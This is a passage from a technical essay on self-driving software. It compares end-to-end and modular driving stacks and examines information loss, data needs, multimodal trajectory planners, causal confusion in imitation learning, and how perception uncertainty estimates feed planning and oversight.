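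Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, takes a similar position. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, criticised the hand-built interfaces that remain in older stacks even where each module is a trained network, in a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He also thinks that combining a rule-based stack with a learned one often gets the worst of both. As evidence that a single network can handle uncertainty, he said that Wayve's cars edge forward at turns where the view is blocked and slow down in fog. These are a company's anecdotes about its own product, but they describe the kind of behaviour one would hope to see.

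The developers' other argument is about training. In a 2025 post reproduced on the blog qwagrox, Elluswamy called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined", and contrasted it with a single network, in which gradients, the corrections that training computes from an error in the output, flow through the whole system. If the planned trajectory is wrong because the network confused a cyclist with a plastic bag, the correction reaches the layers that process the image. Confusing a bag with a newspaper doesn't change the trajectory, so it produces no correction. Training a separate detector usually penalizes both mistakes, whether or not they affect the driving.

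Elluswamy accepts that using one network has a drawback. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he said that Tesla used to build modular software because it was much easier to debug.

### What a planner cannot get back

The argument about lost information has a mathematical form. Let S be the true situation on the road, O the sensor data, and M the message that perception sends to the planner. Perception computes M from O alone, so M cannot contain more information about S than O does:

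I(S; M) ≤ I(S; O)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other on average. This result is the data-processing inequality. A similar result holds for decisions, because any rule for choosing an action from M can be applied to O by computing M first. The best planner that sees O therefore does at least as well as the best planner that sees only M.

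In the pale object example, braking has a loss of 5 and hitting a cyclist has a loss of 100. Suppose the label "plastic bag" covers two equally common kinds of scene, one with a 40% chance of a cyclist and one with a 2% chance. A planner that receives only the label and accounts for the label's error rate will use the average, 21%, and brake every time, for a loss of 5. A planner that receives the actual probability brakes at 40% and drives on at 2%, for an average loss of (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. No planner can recover the difference of 1.5 from the label alone.

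Defenders of modular stacks can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. Suppose perception sends a full belief, meaning the probability b(s) of every possible situation s given everything observed so far. The expected cost of an action a is then

expected cost of a = Σ b(s) × cost(s, a)

The sensor data affect this sum only through b. A planner that receives b can therefore choose as well as one that receives every pixel. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The loss in the example occurred because the interface passed on a label instead of a probability, not because the modules were separate.

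In practice no interface carries the full belief, because even 20 road users who can each do one of three things produce about 3.5 billion combinations. Real interfaces carry separate probabilities for each road user, which also loses information. Suppose two cars ahead, in neighbouring lanes, each have a 50% chance of braking. If exactly one will brake, one lane stays free. If either both brake or both don't, there is a 50% chance that neither lane stays free. Each car's probability of braking is 50% in both cases.

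The belief must also cover everything that affects how good or bad each possible action is, which may include a chicken's legs or a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. So the disagreement is largely about whether engineers can list the relevant quantities in advance. Elluswamy thinks they can't. A defender of modular stacks could reply that the list only has to be complete enough to keep the remaining loss small.

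The inequality also applies inside a single network, because each layer computes its output from the one before. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a bottleneck in DrivoR, which compresses the images from four cameras into 64 vectors before it plans. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives that scores plans out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, DrivoR scored 90.0, and a version that kept about 16,000 vectors scored 90.2. So a fairly narrow interface can preserve almost all of the planning performance, at least on this benchmark, if training determines what goes through it.

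### How much data it takes

An older objection, from Mobileye, is that end-to-end learning needs too much data. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) first considered testing a finished system. Checking that it fails at most once in 1/ε cases, where ε is very small, takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because a smaller test would probably show no failures even if the system failed twice as often. They expected training to need several orders of magnitude more examples than testing.

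For modular stacks, they multiplied failure rates, as Mobileye does for its two perception systems. In their example, an accident happens only if a camera misses a vehicle, the radar misses it too, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Let z₁ to z_T be these events, and suppose that each is at most c times as likely when the earlier ones have happened. Then

P(all of them) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

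With three one-in-a-million events and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers can check each event separately with millions of examples and never need to observe the combination.

The argument holds only if c is small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reasoned that a car directly ahead is easier to detect than one far away, and that strange vehicles appear more often at the roadside than in front of the car. But when a lorry overturns and blocks the lane, overturning also makes it look strange. In the earlier example of two sensors that both do badly in heavy rain, c is 25.

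Later theory on a related problem gives the objection some support. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers a program that applies the same learned step T times, as a language model does when it reasons in writing. The number of training examples needed does not grow with T if the data include every intermediate step, but it can grow in proportion to T if they include only the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an exception in which learning to predict the final answer requires no examples, while learning the individual step requires many. Neither result is about driving, where the steps differ and the intermediate labels cost money.

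There is now direct evidence from driving as well. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple network at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. It learned by imitation to predict the car's own path over the next three seconds. With the error at three seconds scaled so that the worst result is 1, their fitted curve was

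error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

Each doubling of the data removes about a quarter of the gap between the error and the floor of 0.543. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of 0.581, so the floor is about 7% lower. Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 5% would take 273,000. But a larger image network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours, so the diminishing returns were partly due to the smaller network's limits.

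The closed-loop results were worse. On simulated motorways with little traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre once the training data reached 256 hours. This may be partly because the simulator's images differ from real ones, although training on altered images did not help. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), another 2025 study, by Baniodeh and colleagues, found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

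Elluswamy said that Tesla's fleet can produce roughly 500 years of driving data a day, or more than four million hours. At that rate, the fleet would produce 273,000 hours in about an hour and a half. Most of the driving is uneventful, so Tesla searches for rare scenes and collects those. Wayve has fewer resources, and Kendall said that relying on unlimited data would be neither economically nor technically feasible. Wayve therefore also trains world models, networks that simulate how a scene will develop, to get more out of each recording.

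Tesla now carries passengers in Austin with nobody at the wheel, so the need for data has not kept end-to-end policies off the road. The 2016 argument has held up better on the difficulty of checking a finished system. Without assuming independence, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases still takes about three million cases without a failure.

### Why the average of two good plans can be a crash

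The simplest end-to-end policies output one trajectory and imitate human drivers with a squared-error penalty, so they average what the drivers did, as with the partial braking for the pale object. Suppose an obstacle is in the middle of the road, and half of the recorded drivers passed it 2 m to the left and half 2 m to the right. Call these positions −2 and +2. The average penalty for an output a is

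½(a + 2)² + ½(a − 2)² = a² + 4

The average penalty is lowest at a = 0, where the car hits the obstacle. Going left, as half of the drivers do, gives an average penalty of 8, twice as much. Penalising the absolute error instead does not solve the problem, because every position from −2 to +2 then has the same average penalty.

A navigation command can remove some of the ambiguity. Naumann and colleagues gave their model advance notice of turns and lane changes because the network could output only one path. But a route planner usually lacks the information to choose which side to pass a parked van on.

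### Probabilities over a fixed list of trajectories

*VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging by choosing from a list of 4,096 trajectories taken from recorded driving. The list was built by starting with one random trajectory, then repeatedly adding the one whose endpoint was furthest from all those already chosen. Each trajectory is three seconds long, and the car can physically follow all of them because a human drove each one.

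As the car drives, the network compares each trajectory on the list with its features of the scene and gives it a probability. Training treats the listed trajectory closest to the human driver's as the correct answer. Across many similar scenes with the obstacle, the correct answer is "left" half the time and "right" the other half, so the ideal output is 50% for each and close to zero for straight ahead. A penalty lowers the probability of trajectories that would hit another road user or the edge of the road. The car then follows the most probable trajectory, which passes the obstacle on one side.

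On a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, VADv2 scored 85.1 out of 100, and the best earlier system in the comparison scored 76.1. Jiang and colleagues measured the contribution of the probabilities more fairly by replacing only the planning part of VADv2 with one that outputs a single trajectory. On NAVSIM, the probabilistic version scored 90.6 in light traffic and 87.7 in dense traffic, compared with 89.4 and 85.8 for the single-trajectory version. The gain was small in both conditions, and dense traffic lowered the scores of both versions, by 2.9 points for the probabilistic one and 3.6 for the other.

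VADv2 is a jointly trained network because it also learns to detect road users and map the lanes. Its list of trajectories does not depend on those tasks, so an end-to-end policy could use such a list too.

### Diffusion policies

A fixed list of trajectories may not include the right one. Diffusion policies instead generate trajectories, using the same method as many image generators. As *DiffE2E* (2025) describes it, training gradually adds random noise to recorded trajectories, and the network learns to reverse this process using the sensor data. To plan, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Different starting noise can lead to different plans.

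It is not obvious why this avoids averaging, since the network usually learns to remove noise by minimising squared error. In the obstacle example, let x be the noisy sideways position and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The best guess at the original position is

2 tanh(2x/σ²)

With large noise (σ = 4 m) and x = 0.5 m, the network's guess is 0.12 m, almost straight ahead. With σ = 0.5 m and the same x, the guess is almost exactly 2 m. The network still averages, but only over demonstrations that fit the current noisy position, and once the noise is small these are all on one side.

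Diffusion policies can suffer from mode collapse, in which nearly every sample is the same manoeuvre. DiffusionDrive, a widely cited design, addresses this by starting from a set of typical trajectories with a little noise added, which also reduces the number of denoising steps. But *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) reports that DiffusionDrive produces poor trajectories alongside good ones. Each recording contains only one human trajectory, so training corrects only one of the starting points and gives little guidance on the rest. *DiffusionDriveV2* added reinforcement learning, which rewards good trajectories and penalises collisions, and a selector that picks the final plan. *TransDiffuser* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) dropped the typical trajectories and instead trained the network's internal features to be less correlated with one another, which made the plans more varied.

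### Propose, then score

DrivoR also generates several plans, but a separate component evaluates them. The model proposes 64 trajectories, and training corrects only the one closest to the human's. In the obstacle example, one proposal can learn to pass on the left and another on the right, because neither has to fit the demonstrations that pass on the other side.

A scorer then takes each proposed trajectory and the 64 vectors that describe the scene, and predicts six scores for things such as collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. The car follows the trajectory with the best combination of scores. The scorer learns from a program that computes the true scores from the recorded scene. Labelled objects therefore affect DrivoR's training through the collision score, even though DrivoR never learns to draw boxes around objects. Changing the weights of the six scores makes the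 car more cautious or faster without retraining.

DrivoR scored 80.1 on NAVSIM with one proposed trajectory, 87.6 with eight and 90.0 with 64, but 128 brought no further gain. Using separate parts to propose and score trajectories also helped, as a version that used one shared part for both reached only 84.7.

The table gives the papers' reported results on the first version of NAVSIM. The systems differ in training data, sensors and image networks, so the differences in results are not all due to how they plan.

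| System | How it chooses a plan | NAVSIM-v1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Network without cameras | One trajectory from the car's own motion and route command | 65.6 |
| UniAD | One trajectory | 83.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | Diffusion from typical trajectories | 88.1 |
| VADv2 | Most probable of 4,096 | 89.3 |
| DrivoR | Best-scored of 64 | 93.7 |
| TransDiffuser | Diffusion without typical trajectories | 94.85 |
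| Human driver | – | 94.8 |

A score close to the human's does not mean that these systems drive as well as people. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) describes this version of NAVSIM as largely saturated and points out that it always starts from the human driver's position, so it does not test whether a system can recover from its own mistakes. NAVSIM-v2 adds shifted starting positions and uses a different scoring formula. DrivoR scored 48.3 on NAVSIM-v2, or 54.6 with extra simulated training data. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic images, DrivoR had the best result of the systems compared but completed only half of the route on average.

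### Several plans, but only one reading of the scene

All three methods represent a spread over plausible manoeuvres, which is different from doubt about what is on the road. For a policy that imitates people, the probability of an action a given the sensor data o combines the two:

P(a | o) = Σ P(a | s) × P(s | o)

P(a | s) is how often drivers choose action a in situation s, and P(s | o) is the probability of that situation given the observation o. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and drivers pass it on either side equally often. The output is 50% left and 50% right, and both are fine. Now suppose the pale object is equally likely to be a bag or a cyclist, and drivers always brake for cyclists and never for bags. The output is 50% brake and 50% drive on, and driving on could kill someone. The probabilities alone don't show whether a split arises because drivers act differently in the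 same situation or because the situation itself is uncertain.

A concentrated distribution can be just as misleading. Suppose the cyclist in the rain cape produces almost the same internal features as a plastic bag, and the training data contained many bags but no capes. Drivers went straight past 99% of the objects that produced these features, so the network gives "drive on" a probability of 99%, which matches the training data but is wrong for the cyclist. *PRISM* (2026) similarly criticizes VAD, VADv2's predecessor, for treating its internal features as point estimates. A single network can therefore contain the same kind of point estimates that modular stacks pass between programs, and they are harder to find there.

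Jiang and colleagues treat the probability of VADv2's chosen trajectory as the model's confidence, and suggest that a car could switch to conventional rule-based planning when this probability is low. Such a car might switch at the parked van, where the probability is 50% but there is no danger, and it would not switch for the cyclist in the cape.

DrivoR's collision score comes closer to measuring uncertainty about the scene. If 5% of similar-looking training scenes led to a collision, the ideal score would reflect that rate. But the scorer uses the same 64 vectors as the part that proposes trajectories. If the cyclist is missing from them, the scorer may give a high score to a trajectory that hits the cyclist, and generating more proposals will not help. Developers can add outputs that estimate this kind of uncertainty, or use groups of networks and separate failure detectors to look for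 it.

### Copying the wrong cue

The case for a single network depends on the network making good use of the extra information it receives. The network may instead learn to rely on cues that merely accompany the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem of learning from demonstrations.

One common form is the copycat problem, in which a policy given its recent history learns to repeat its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied this form. Ten minutes of driving at ten frames a second gives 6,000 frames. If the driver starts or stops braking 20 times, a policy that always repeats the previous choice is right in 99.7% of frames without using any information about the road, but it is wrong in all 20 frames that needed a decision. A related form is the inertia problem, in which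 a policy given its speed learns that stopped cars stay stopped, and may then fail to pull away.

An open-loop test can hide this, because the recording keeps supplying the human's last action. Naumann and colleagues therefore left past motion out of their network's input. The network without cameras in the table also shows how much such cues can contribute to a score, since it reached 65.6 with no view of the road.

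Misleading cues can come from the images too. Zhang and colleagues note that large pretrained image networks preserve details of the sky and buildings, and that a policy with limited training data easily learns to use them. Masking these areas did not improve planning, because the network had already mixed background information into its features for the rest of the image. They instead used perception modules as teachers, only during training, to suppress background features and group scenes with similar traffic. Suppressing the background improved all six driving networks they tried, by 0.3 to 1.0 points on NAVSIM-v2. Grouping similar scenes raised DrivoR's score from 46.3, its average over five training runs, to 47.7.

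Elluswamy acknowledges that an end-to-end network can learn to act on coincidences. He estimates that Tesla's network takes in about two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, covering 30 seconds, and reduces them to two outputs, steering and acceleration. It has to learn to brake because of the turn signal on the car in front, not because of something else that happened to be in view. Tesla relies on rare and varied data to keep the network from learning such coincidences, and finds that training it to reconstruct the scene in 3D also helps.

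More data will not always fix causal confusion. In the robot policy studied in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), copying an input was the exact solution to the training problem, so no amount of data would have removed the shortcut. *Fighting Copycat Agents* offers a remedy for repeated actions, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network's attention. But the 2026 paper observes that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that one of these fixes works for another form. The remedy that works across forms is to let the policy act, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and train on the answers, but this is expensive.

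Modular stacks can have the same problem, since a trained detector can also learn to rely on the background. But a narrow interface between modules limits how far the problem can spread. A planner that receives only boxes and lane lines cannot learn to brake in response to the colour of the sky. If it learns by imitation and also receives its own previous action, it can still learn to copy that action.

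## The case for joint training with explicit uncertainty estimates

A narrow interface filters out misleading cues before they reach the planner, but it also filters out useful detail. Joint training aims to keep that detail while still producing readable outputs. It adjusts every layer to reduce planning errors, as in an end-to-end policy, but the parts that detect objects and lane lines also learn from their own labels. Since 2025, several research groups have added an estimate of how far off each readable output could be. They hope this will make the planner more cautious where perception is poor.

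### UniAD and its learned interfaces

The design goes back mainly to UniAD, a network Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). They argued that engineers should choose and train perception tasks for their value to the final plan. UniAD turns camera images into top-down features of the scene. Separate parts of the network then track road users, map the road, forecast each road user's path, forecast which areas will be occupied, and plan.

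These parts exchange queries. Each query is a list of learned numbers that usually represents one road user or map element. The network can decode a query into a box for people to read, but the next part receives the query itself. If the box is slightly wrong, the planner may still have information that makes up for it. In one reported example, the planned path stayed reasonable although the tracker had missed some objects.

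Hu and colleagues tested the value of the extra tasks on nuScenes by training versions with different parts.

| What the network learns | Average error of the plan | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, as separate outputs from shared features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Tracking, mapping, path forecasts and planning, connected | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All tasks, connected | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

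Adding extra tasks with separate outputs made planning slightly worse than having no extra tasks, and the improvement came from connecting the parts. But these are open-loop results, and the survey *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that UniAD was not demonstrated in closed loop. *UniTeD* (2026) reported that learning perception and planning together scored 2.8 points higher than learning them separately, on the 100-point scale of the first version of NAVSIM.

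UniAD partly accounts for perception errors during training. Its forecasts start from the tracker's estimated position, which may be wrong, so it trains on recorded paths adjusted to be physically possible from that position. This reduced the error at the end of the forecast from 1.10 m to 1.00 m.

However, the last planning step discards uncertainty. UniAD converts its occupancy forecast into a map in which each cell is either occupied or free, then pushes the trajectory away from occupied cells. If the cut-off were 50%, a cell with a 40% chance of containing a cyclist would have no effect. The step still lowered the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, although the plan's error one second ahead rose from 0.44 m to 0.54 m.

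### Waymo's version

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a similar combination. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned features, and gradients pass through the whole model during training. The model also produces descriptions of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third part uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate trajectories. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both objects and learned sensor features among the model's internal data.

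Waymo says the structured outputs make it possible to check trajectories while driving, run simulations efficiently and give clear feedback during training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate AI-based program checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

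Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo gave no test results to support this, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo promotes also favour its own head start. Waymo's mileage shows that a system combining learned features with structured outputs can work commercially, but not how much each component contributes.

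Waymo does not say in either post whether the objects carry probabilities or whether the checking program uses them. Like DrivoR's scorer, the check could also miss the same things as the planner, because the objects come from the same part of the model that supplies the planner's features.

### Why the usual error measure leads to a Laplace scale

UniUncer (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends existing networks to attach uncertainty to such outputs. It represents a lane line as a chain of points and a road user as five points (the four corners and the centre). It predicts x and y for each point, as an ordinary network does, and also predicts how uncertain each coordinate is.

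The method follows from the way most detectors already learn. They usually minimise the absolute error |v − μ|, where v is the true coordinate and μ the predicted one. Now suppose that the true coordinate follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at μ and falls off exponentially on both sides:

f(v) = (1 / 2b) × exp(−|v − μ| / b)

The scale b sets the width. Making the true coordinate as probable as possible means minimising the negative logarithm of f:

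−ln f(v) = ln(2b) + |v − μ| / b

If b is the same for every point, the first term is constant and only the absolute error matters. Training a detector to minimise absolute error is therefore equivalent to assuming that its errors follow a Laplace distribution with one fixed width. UniUncer instead has the network predict b for each coordinate. A larger b reduces the penalty for an error but increases ln(2b), so the network cannot lower its total penalty by predicting high uncertainty everywhere.

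The penalty is lowest when b equals the average absolute error. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between three scenes, and its estimate of a kerb point is off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 m in them. The best b is then 0.3 m. In a Laplace distribution, 95% of true values lie within about 3b of the estimate, here 0.9 m.

Dividing the error by b also changes what the network learns. The training signal for a coordinate's predicted position is only a tenth as strong when b is 1 m as when it is 0.1 m, so hard-to-see points have less influence. For road users, Gao and colleagues add ordinary absolute error to the training penalty, which gives errors on difficult points more weight. For lanes, they use only the Laplace penalty.

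Like Trajectron++, the network may be overconfident. If it fits its training data very closely, it learns small values of b even when its errors on new roads are larger.

A separate scale for each corner is more informative than one for the whole vehicle. In Gao and colleagues' examples, the side of a car that the cameras can see has lower uncertainty than the hidden side. But UniUncer treats the coordinates separately, so it does not distinguish a car that is a metre further away than estimated from one that is a metre longer. Like a tracker's covariance, the scales give no information about an object's class or about objects the network missed.

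### From the scale to the plan

UniUncer encodes each point's position and scale b as learned features, combines them with the queries for lanes and road users, and passes the modified queries to the planner in place of the originals. The planner has to learn from recorded driving how to respond when b is large, because no explicit rule, such as a chance constraint, sets how much room to leave.

The other addition is a gate that controls how much the planner relies on past information. The network condenses the modified queries into one summary and uses it to compute weights between 0 and 1. In SparseDrive, one of the two networks that Gao and colleagues extended, each past moment gets one weight, which multiplies the object features stored from that moment. DiffusionDrive doesn't store such features, so its gate instead scales the car's own past speeds, accelerations and navigation commands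 before they reach the planner.

The gate should let the planner rely less on history when that history is unreliable, which could also limit the copycat problem. But the gate's weights are learned, and nothing in the design forces them down as uncertainty rises. In Gao and colleagues' example, the planner used a wider range of history in a complex scene with many objects, and mostly speed and acceleration along one axis in a simple scene. Using more history in the complex scene may be sensible, since earlier observations can be the best evidence when the current view is poor.

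### How much UniUncer improved driving

On nuScenes, Gao and colleagues added the parts to SparseDrive in steps.

| Version | Average trajectory error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| With map uncertainty | 0.61 m | 0.08% |
| With road-user uncertainty | 0.57 m | 0.11% |
| With both | 0.56 m | 0.09% |
| With both and the gate | 0.57 m | 0.07% |

The 7% reduction in trajectory error came from the road-user estimates. Map uncertainty alone made no difference, which suggests that the extra parameters alone did not cause the gain. Collision rates barely changed. The final improvement was only one in 10,000, and the road-user estimates on their own raised the rate. These are open-loop results, so a lower error means that the plan was closer to what the human driver did. The additions slowed the network only slightly, from 6.6 to 6.1 frames a second on the same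 graphics card.

The second test used NAVSIM-v2's hard test set. Xing, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Mimir* (2025) that the set's first stage uses 450 real frames and its second uses 5,462 synthetic frames. The synthetic frames show follow-up scenes from shifted positions, to approximate what could happen after the first plan. This test is closer to closed-loop driving than nuScenes, but the car does not drive continuously. The overall score is lower than either stage's score because it is roughly their product.

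| Version | First stage | Second stage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 65.5 | 39.6 | 25.9 |
| With road-user uncertainty | 65.5 | 40.6 | 26.7 |
| With road-user uncertainty and the gate | 64.1 | 43.4 | 28.7 |

Gao and colleagues describe the overall gain of 2.8 points as 10.8%. Of those points, 0.8 came with the uncertainty estimates and 2.0 with the gate. They did not test a gate that received ordinary queries without uncertainty. Such a gate might do just as well, for example by ignoring the car's past motion when the second stage places the car somewhere unexpected.

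The first-stage score fell, partly because more plans left the drivable area. Gao and colleagues attribute the second-stage gain to synthetic images, whose visual artefacts confuse perception and make uncertainty estimates especially useful. That is plausible, but the improvement appeared on synthetic images and not on real ones. NAVSIM-v2 also lacks suitable map labels, so this test left out map uncertainty.

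The choice of baseline matters about as much as the method. DiffusionDrive scored 25.9 when Gao and colleagues tested it, but 28.9 when Xing and colleagues tested it with a larger image network. That difference is slightly larger than UniUncer's whole improvement.

### Uncertain road edges, surfaces and goals

Other papers estimate uncertainty for different outputs. *UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for the map, *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) for the road surface, and Mimir for the point the car is heading towards. The table gives the comparison from each paper that best isolates the effect of uncertainty. The measures and test sets differ, so the results cannot be used to rank the systems.

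| System | What it estimates | How the planner uses it | Without → with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UncAD | Position of lane lines and road edges | As an input, and to reject trajectories | Leaving the drivable area: 1.06% → 0.80% of steps |
| SUPER-AD | Whether each patch of ground is drivable | To score trajectories | Driving score: 66.6 → 69.2 |
| Mimir | Car's position four seconds ahead | To weight guidance from that position | Driving score: 31.1 → 33.3 |

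UncAD uses the same Laplace penalty as UniUncer, but only for map points. The network proposes several trajectories, and a selection rule sets a trajectory's score to zero if it passes too close to an uncertain road edge. In the table's comparison, the version without uncertainty checked only for collisions with road users. Requiring a fixed distance from the estimated road edge might have achieved the same reduction, so the result is clearer evidence for checking the edge than for estimating its uncertainty.

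Beyond a certain point, greater uncertainty about the edge (a larger b) can also make the rule more permissive. The rule rejects a trajectory point when ln(2b) + d/b is below a threshold, where d is the distance to the estimated edge. For one coordinate and a threshold of 1, with distances in metres, it keeps the car 0.38 m from the edge if b is 0.2 m, and 0.50 m if b is 0.5 m. But the distance shrinks to 0.31 m when b is 1 m, and to zero when b reaches 1.36 m. A higher threshold raises the value of b at which the distance starts to shrink, and may put it beyond the values that occur in practice.

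The other results for UncAD are mixed. Adding map uncertainty to the network VAD reduced departures from the drivable area from 1.39% to 1.01%, but collisions rose from 0.23% to 0.25%. The full system reduced both, to 0.80% and 0.17%, partly because it gave VAD several trajectories to choose from instead of one. UncAD hardly changed SparseDrive's trajectory error, and the same was true of UniUncer's map estimates on their own. UncAD did reduce SparseDrive's departures from the drivable area, which Gao and colleagues did not measure on nuScenes.

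Ryu and colleagues object that the uncertainty estimate for a road edge is least reliable when the network has put the edge in the wrong place, which is when the planner needs it most. SUPER-AD instead divides a top-down view into small cells. For each cell, the network predicts a score for every surface class and a standard deviation for that score. SUPER-AD then repeatedly adds random noise with that standard deviation, converts the noisy scores into probabilities and averages them. If the scores without noise give "drivable" a probability of 88%, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 3, the averaged probability is about 72%.

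The planner converts this probability p into a safety score:

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

H measures ambiguity, from 0 when p is 0% or 100% to 1 when p is 50%. In the example, the noise lowers S from 0.68 to 0.53. Each proposed trajectory's safety score is the lowest S along its path, and the planner discards any trajectory that crosses cells it classifies as non-drivable. Because H depends only on p, and S always rises with p, the formula ranks paths exactly as p alone would. It changes only how much the safety score weighs relative to the planner's other criteria. The information about uncertainty therefore comes from the noise averaged into p.

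SUPER-AD has the best control of these studies because Ryu and colleagues also tested its readable map of the drivable surface without uncertainty estimates. On a set of difficult and safety-critical scenes, adding the map raised the score from 59.7 to 66.6, and adding uncertainty raised it to 69.2, so most of the improvement came from the map itself. Estimating uncertainty for road edges instead gave 59.0, slightly below the original 59.7, though this was Ryu and colleagues' own version of a competing approach.

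Mimir first chooses one of 8,192 possible goal points, then adjusts it and estimates the uncertainty in each coordinate as a Laplace scale. A small network turns the scales into a weight that multiplies the scene features around the goal, so the planner can rely less on those features when the goal is uncertain. Without the scales, a wrong goal could pull the whole trajectory off course.

In Xing and colleagues' tests, adding a goal to DiffusionDrive raised the NAVSIM-v2 score from 28.9 to 31.1, and adding the Laplace scale raised it to 33.3. A Gaussian version stayed at 31.1 and trained unstably, which the researchers attribute to its squared penalty. An error ten times the scale adds 50 to the Gaussian penalty but 10 to the Laplace one. Because the Gaussian version also estimated uncertainty but did not raise the score, some of the Laplace version's benefit may come from a training penalty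 that tolerates outliers.

The Laplace scale mainly made successive plans more consistent. Mimir's second-stage consistency score fell from 69.4 to 53.7 when the goal was added, then recovered to 64.1 with the scale. Its collision-avoidance score remained slightly below that of the original DiffusionDrive. Like VADv2's probabilities, the goal's uncertainty mixes doubt about the scene with differences in how people drive, for example at a fork where both roads are acceptable.

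### Do these planners treat perception as certain?

Ryu and colleagues call current end-to-end systems "fundamentally uncertainty-blind", and Gao and colleagues say that most treat perception outputs as fully reliable. This fairly describes the systems' readable outputs. VAD predicts a single position for each lane line, and UniAD's last planning step uses a map without probabilities.

It describes the whole planner less accurately. In UniAD and many of its successors, the planner also receives learned features, which may preserve signs of uncertainty such as a blurred outline. UniAD produced a reasonable plan despite missing objects, which would be hard to explain if its planner relied only on the list of detections. A network trained on its own imperfect perception can also learn how much to rely on it, without expressing this as a number.

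The small gains from explicit estimates also support this view. If planners had no information about uncertainty, supplying it should often make a large difference, but map uncertainty alone did not improve SparseDrive's plans. The gains may also be small because the estimates were poor or because these tests rarely reward caution. The case for explicit estimates is therefore stronger for oversight, where people need to see the uncertainty, than for driving quality.

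### Whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean

Oversight depends on calibration, but none of the four papers reports a calibration measure for its own estimates. Gao and colleagues call their estimates "well-calibrated", but support this with example scenes. Ryu and colleagues cite high calibration errors in existing systems as a reason for their work, then evaluate SUPER-AD by its driving scores. Yang and colleagues and Xing and colleagues also report only driving results and examples.

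Researchers could check UniUncer's Laplace scales with the labelled data they already use. If the scales are right, about 63% of true coordinates should lie within one scale, b, of the estimate, 86% within 2b and 95% within 3b. They could do this separately for near and distant objects or for day and night.

Good driving scores cannot replace this test. Suppose every b is half as large as it should be. UniUncer's planner is trained with those values and can learn to treat a reported 0.2 m as 0.4 m, so its plans may be no worse. But an engineer reading the log would still underestimate the uncertainty, and a separate safety program that used b to set a distance would get that distance wrong. UncAD's fixed threshold is more vulnerable to such errors than a learned input, although developers could tune it to compensate.

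*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses a more demanding test, which checks whether a policy's uncertainty predicts bad driving. This matters more to someone overseeing a car than whether a kerb is 20 cm from its estimated position. The study sorts about 113,000 simulated drives into ten groups by the policy's epistemic uncertainty, estimated by switching off random parts of the network. The share of drives that ended in a collision, left the road or did not finish rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. After fitting a simple formula to convert uncertainty into a failure probability, the study measured an expected calibration error of 0.014 on held-out maps.

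### Unfamiliar scenes

The four systems estimate mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Gao and colleagues leave epistemic uncertainty to future work, and Ryu and colleagues do the same for uncertainty that comes from the model itself. This limitation comes from the training method. The network learns b from its errors on labelled examples, so it can learn that distant or blurred objects are hard to locate. But b is itself a prediction from the same network, and training doesn't ensure that it will be large in an unfamiliar scene. The network could place five precise points around the cyclist in the rain cape and still classify the cyclist as something harmless.

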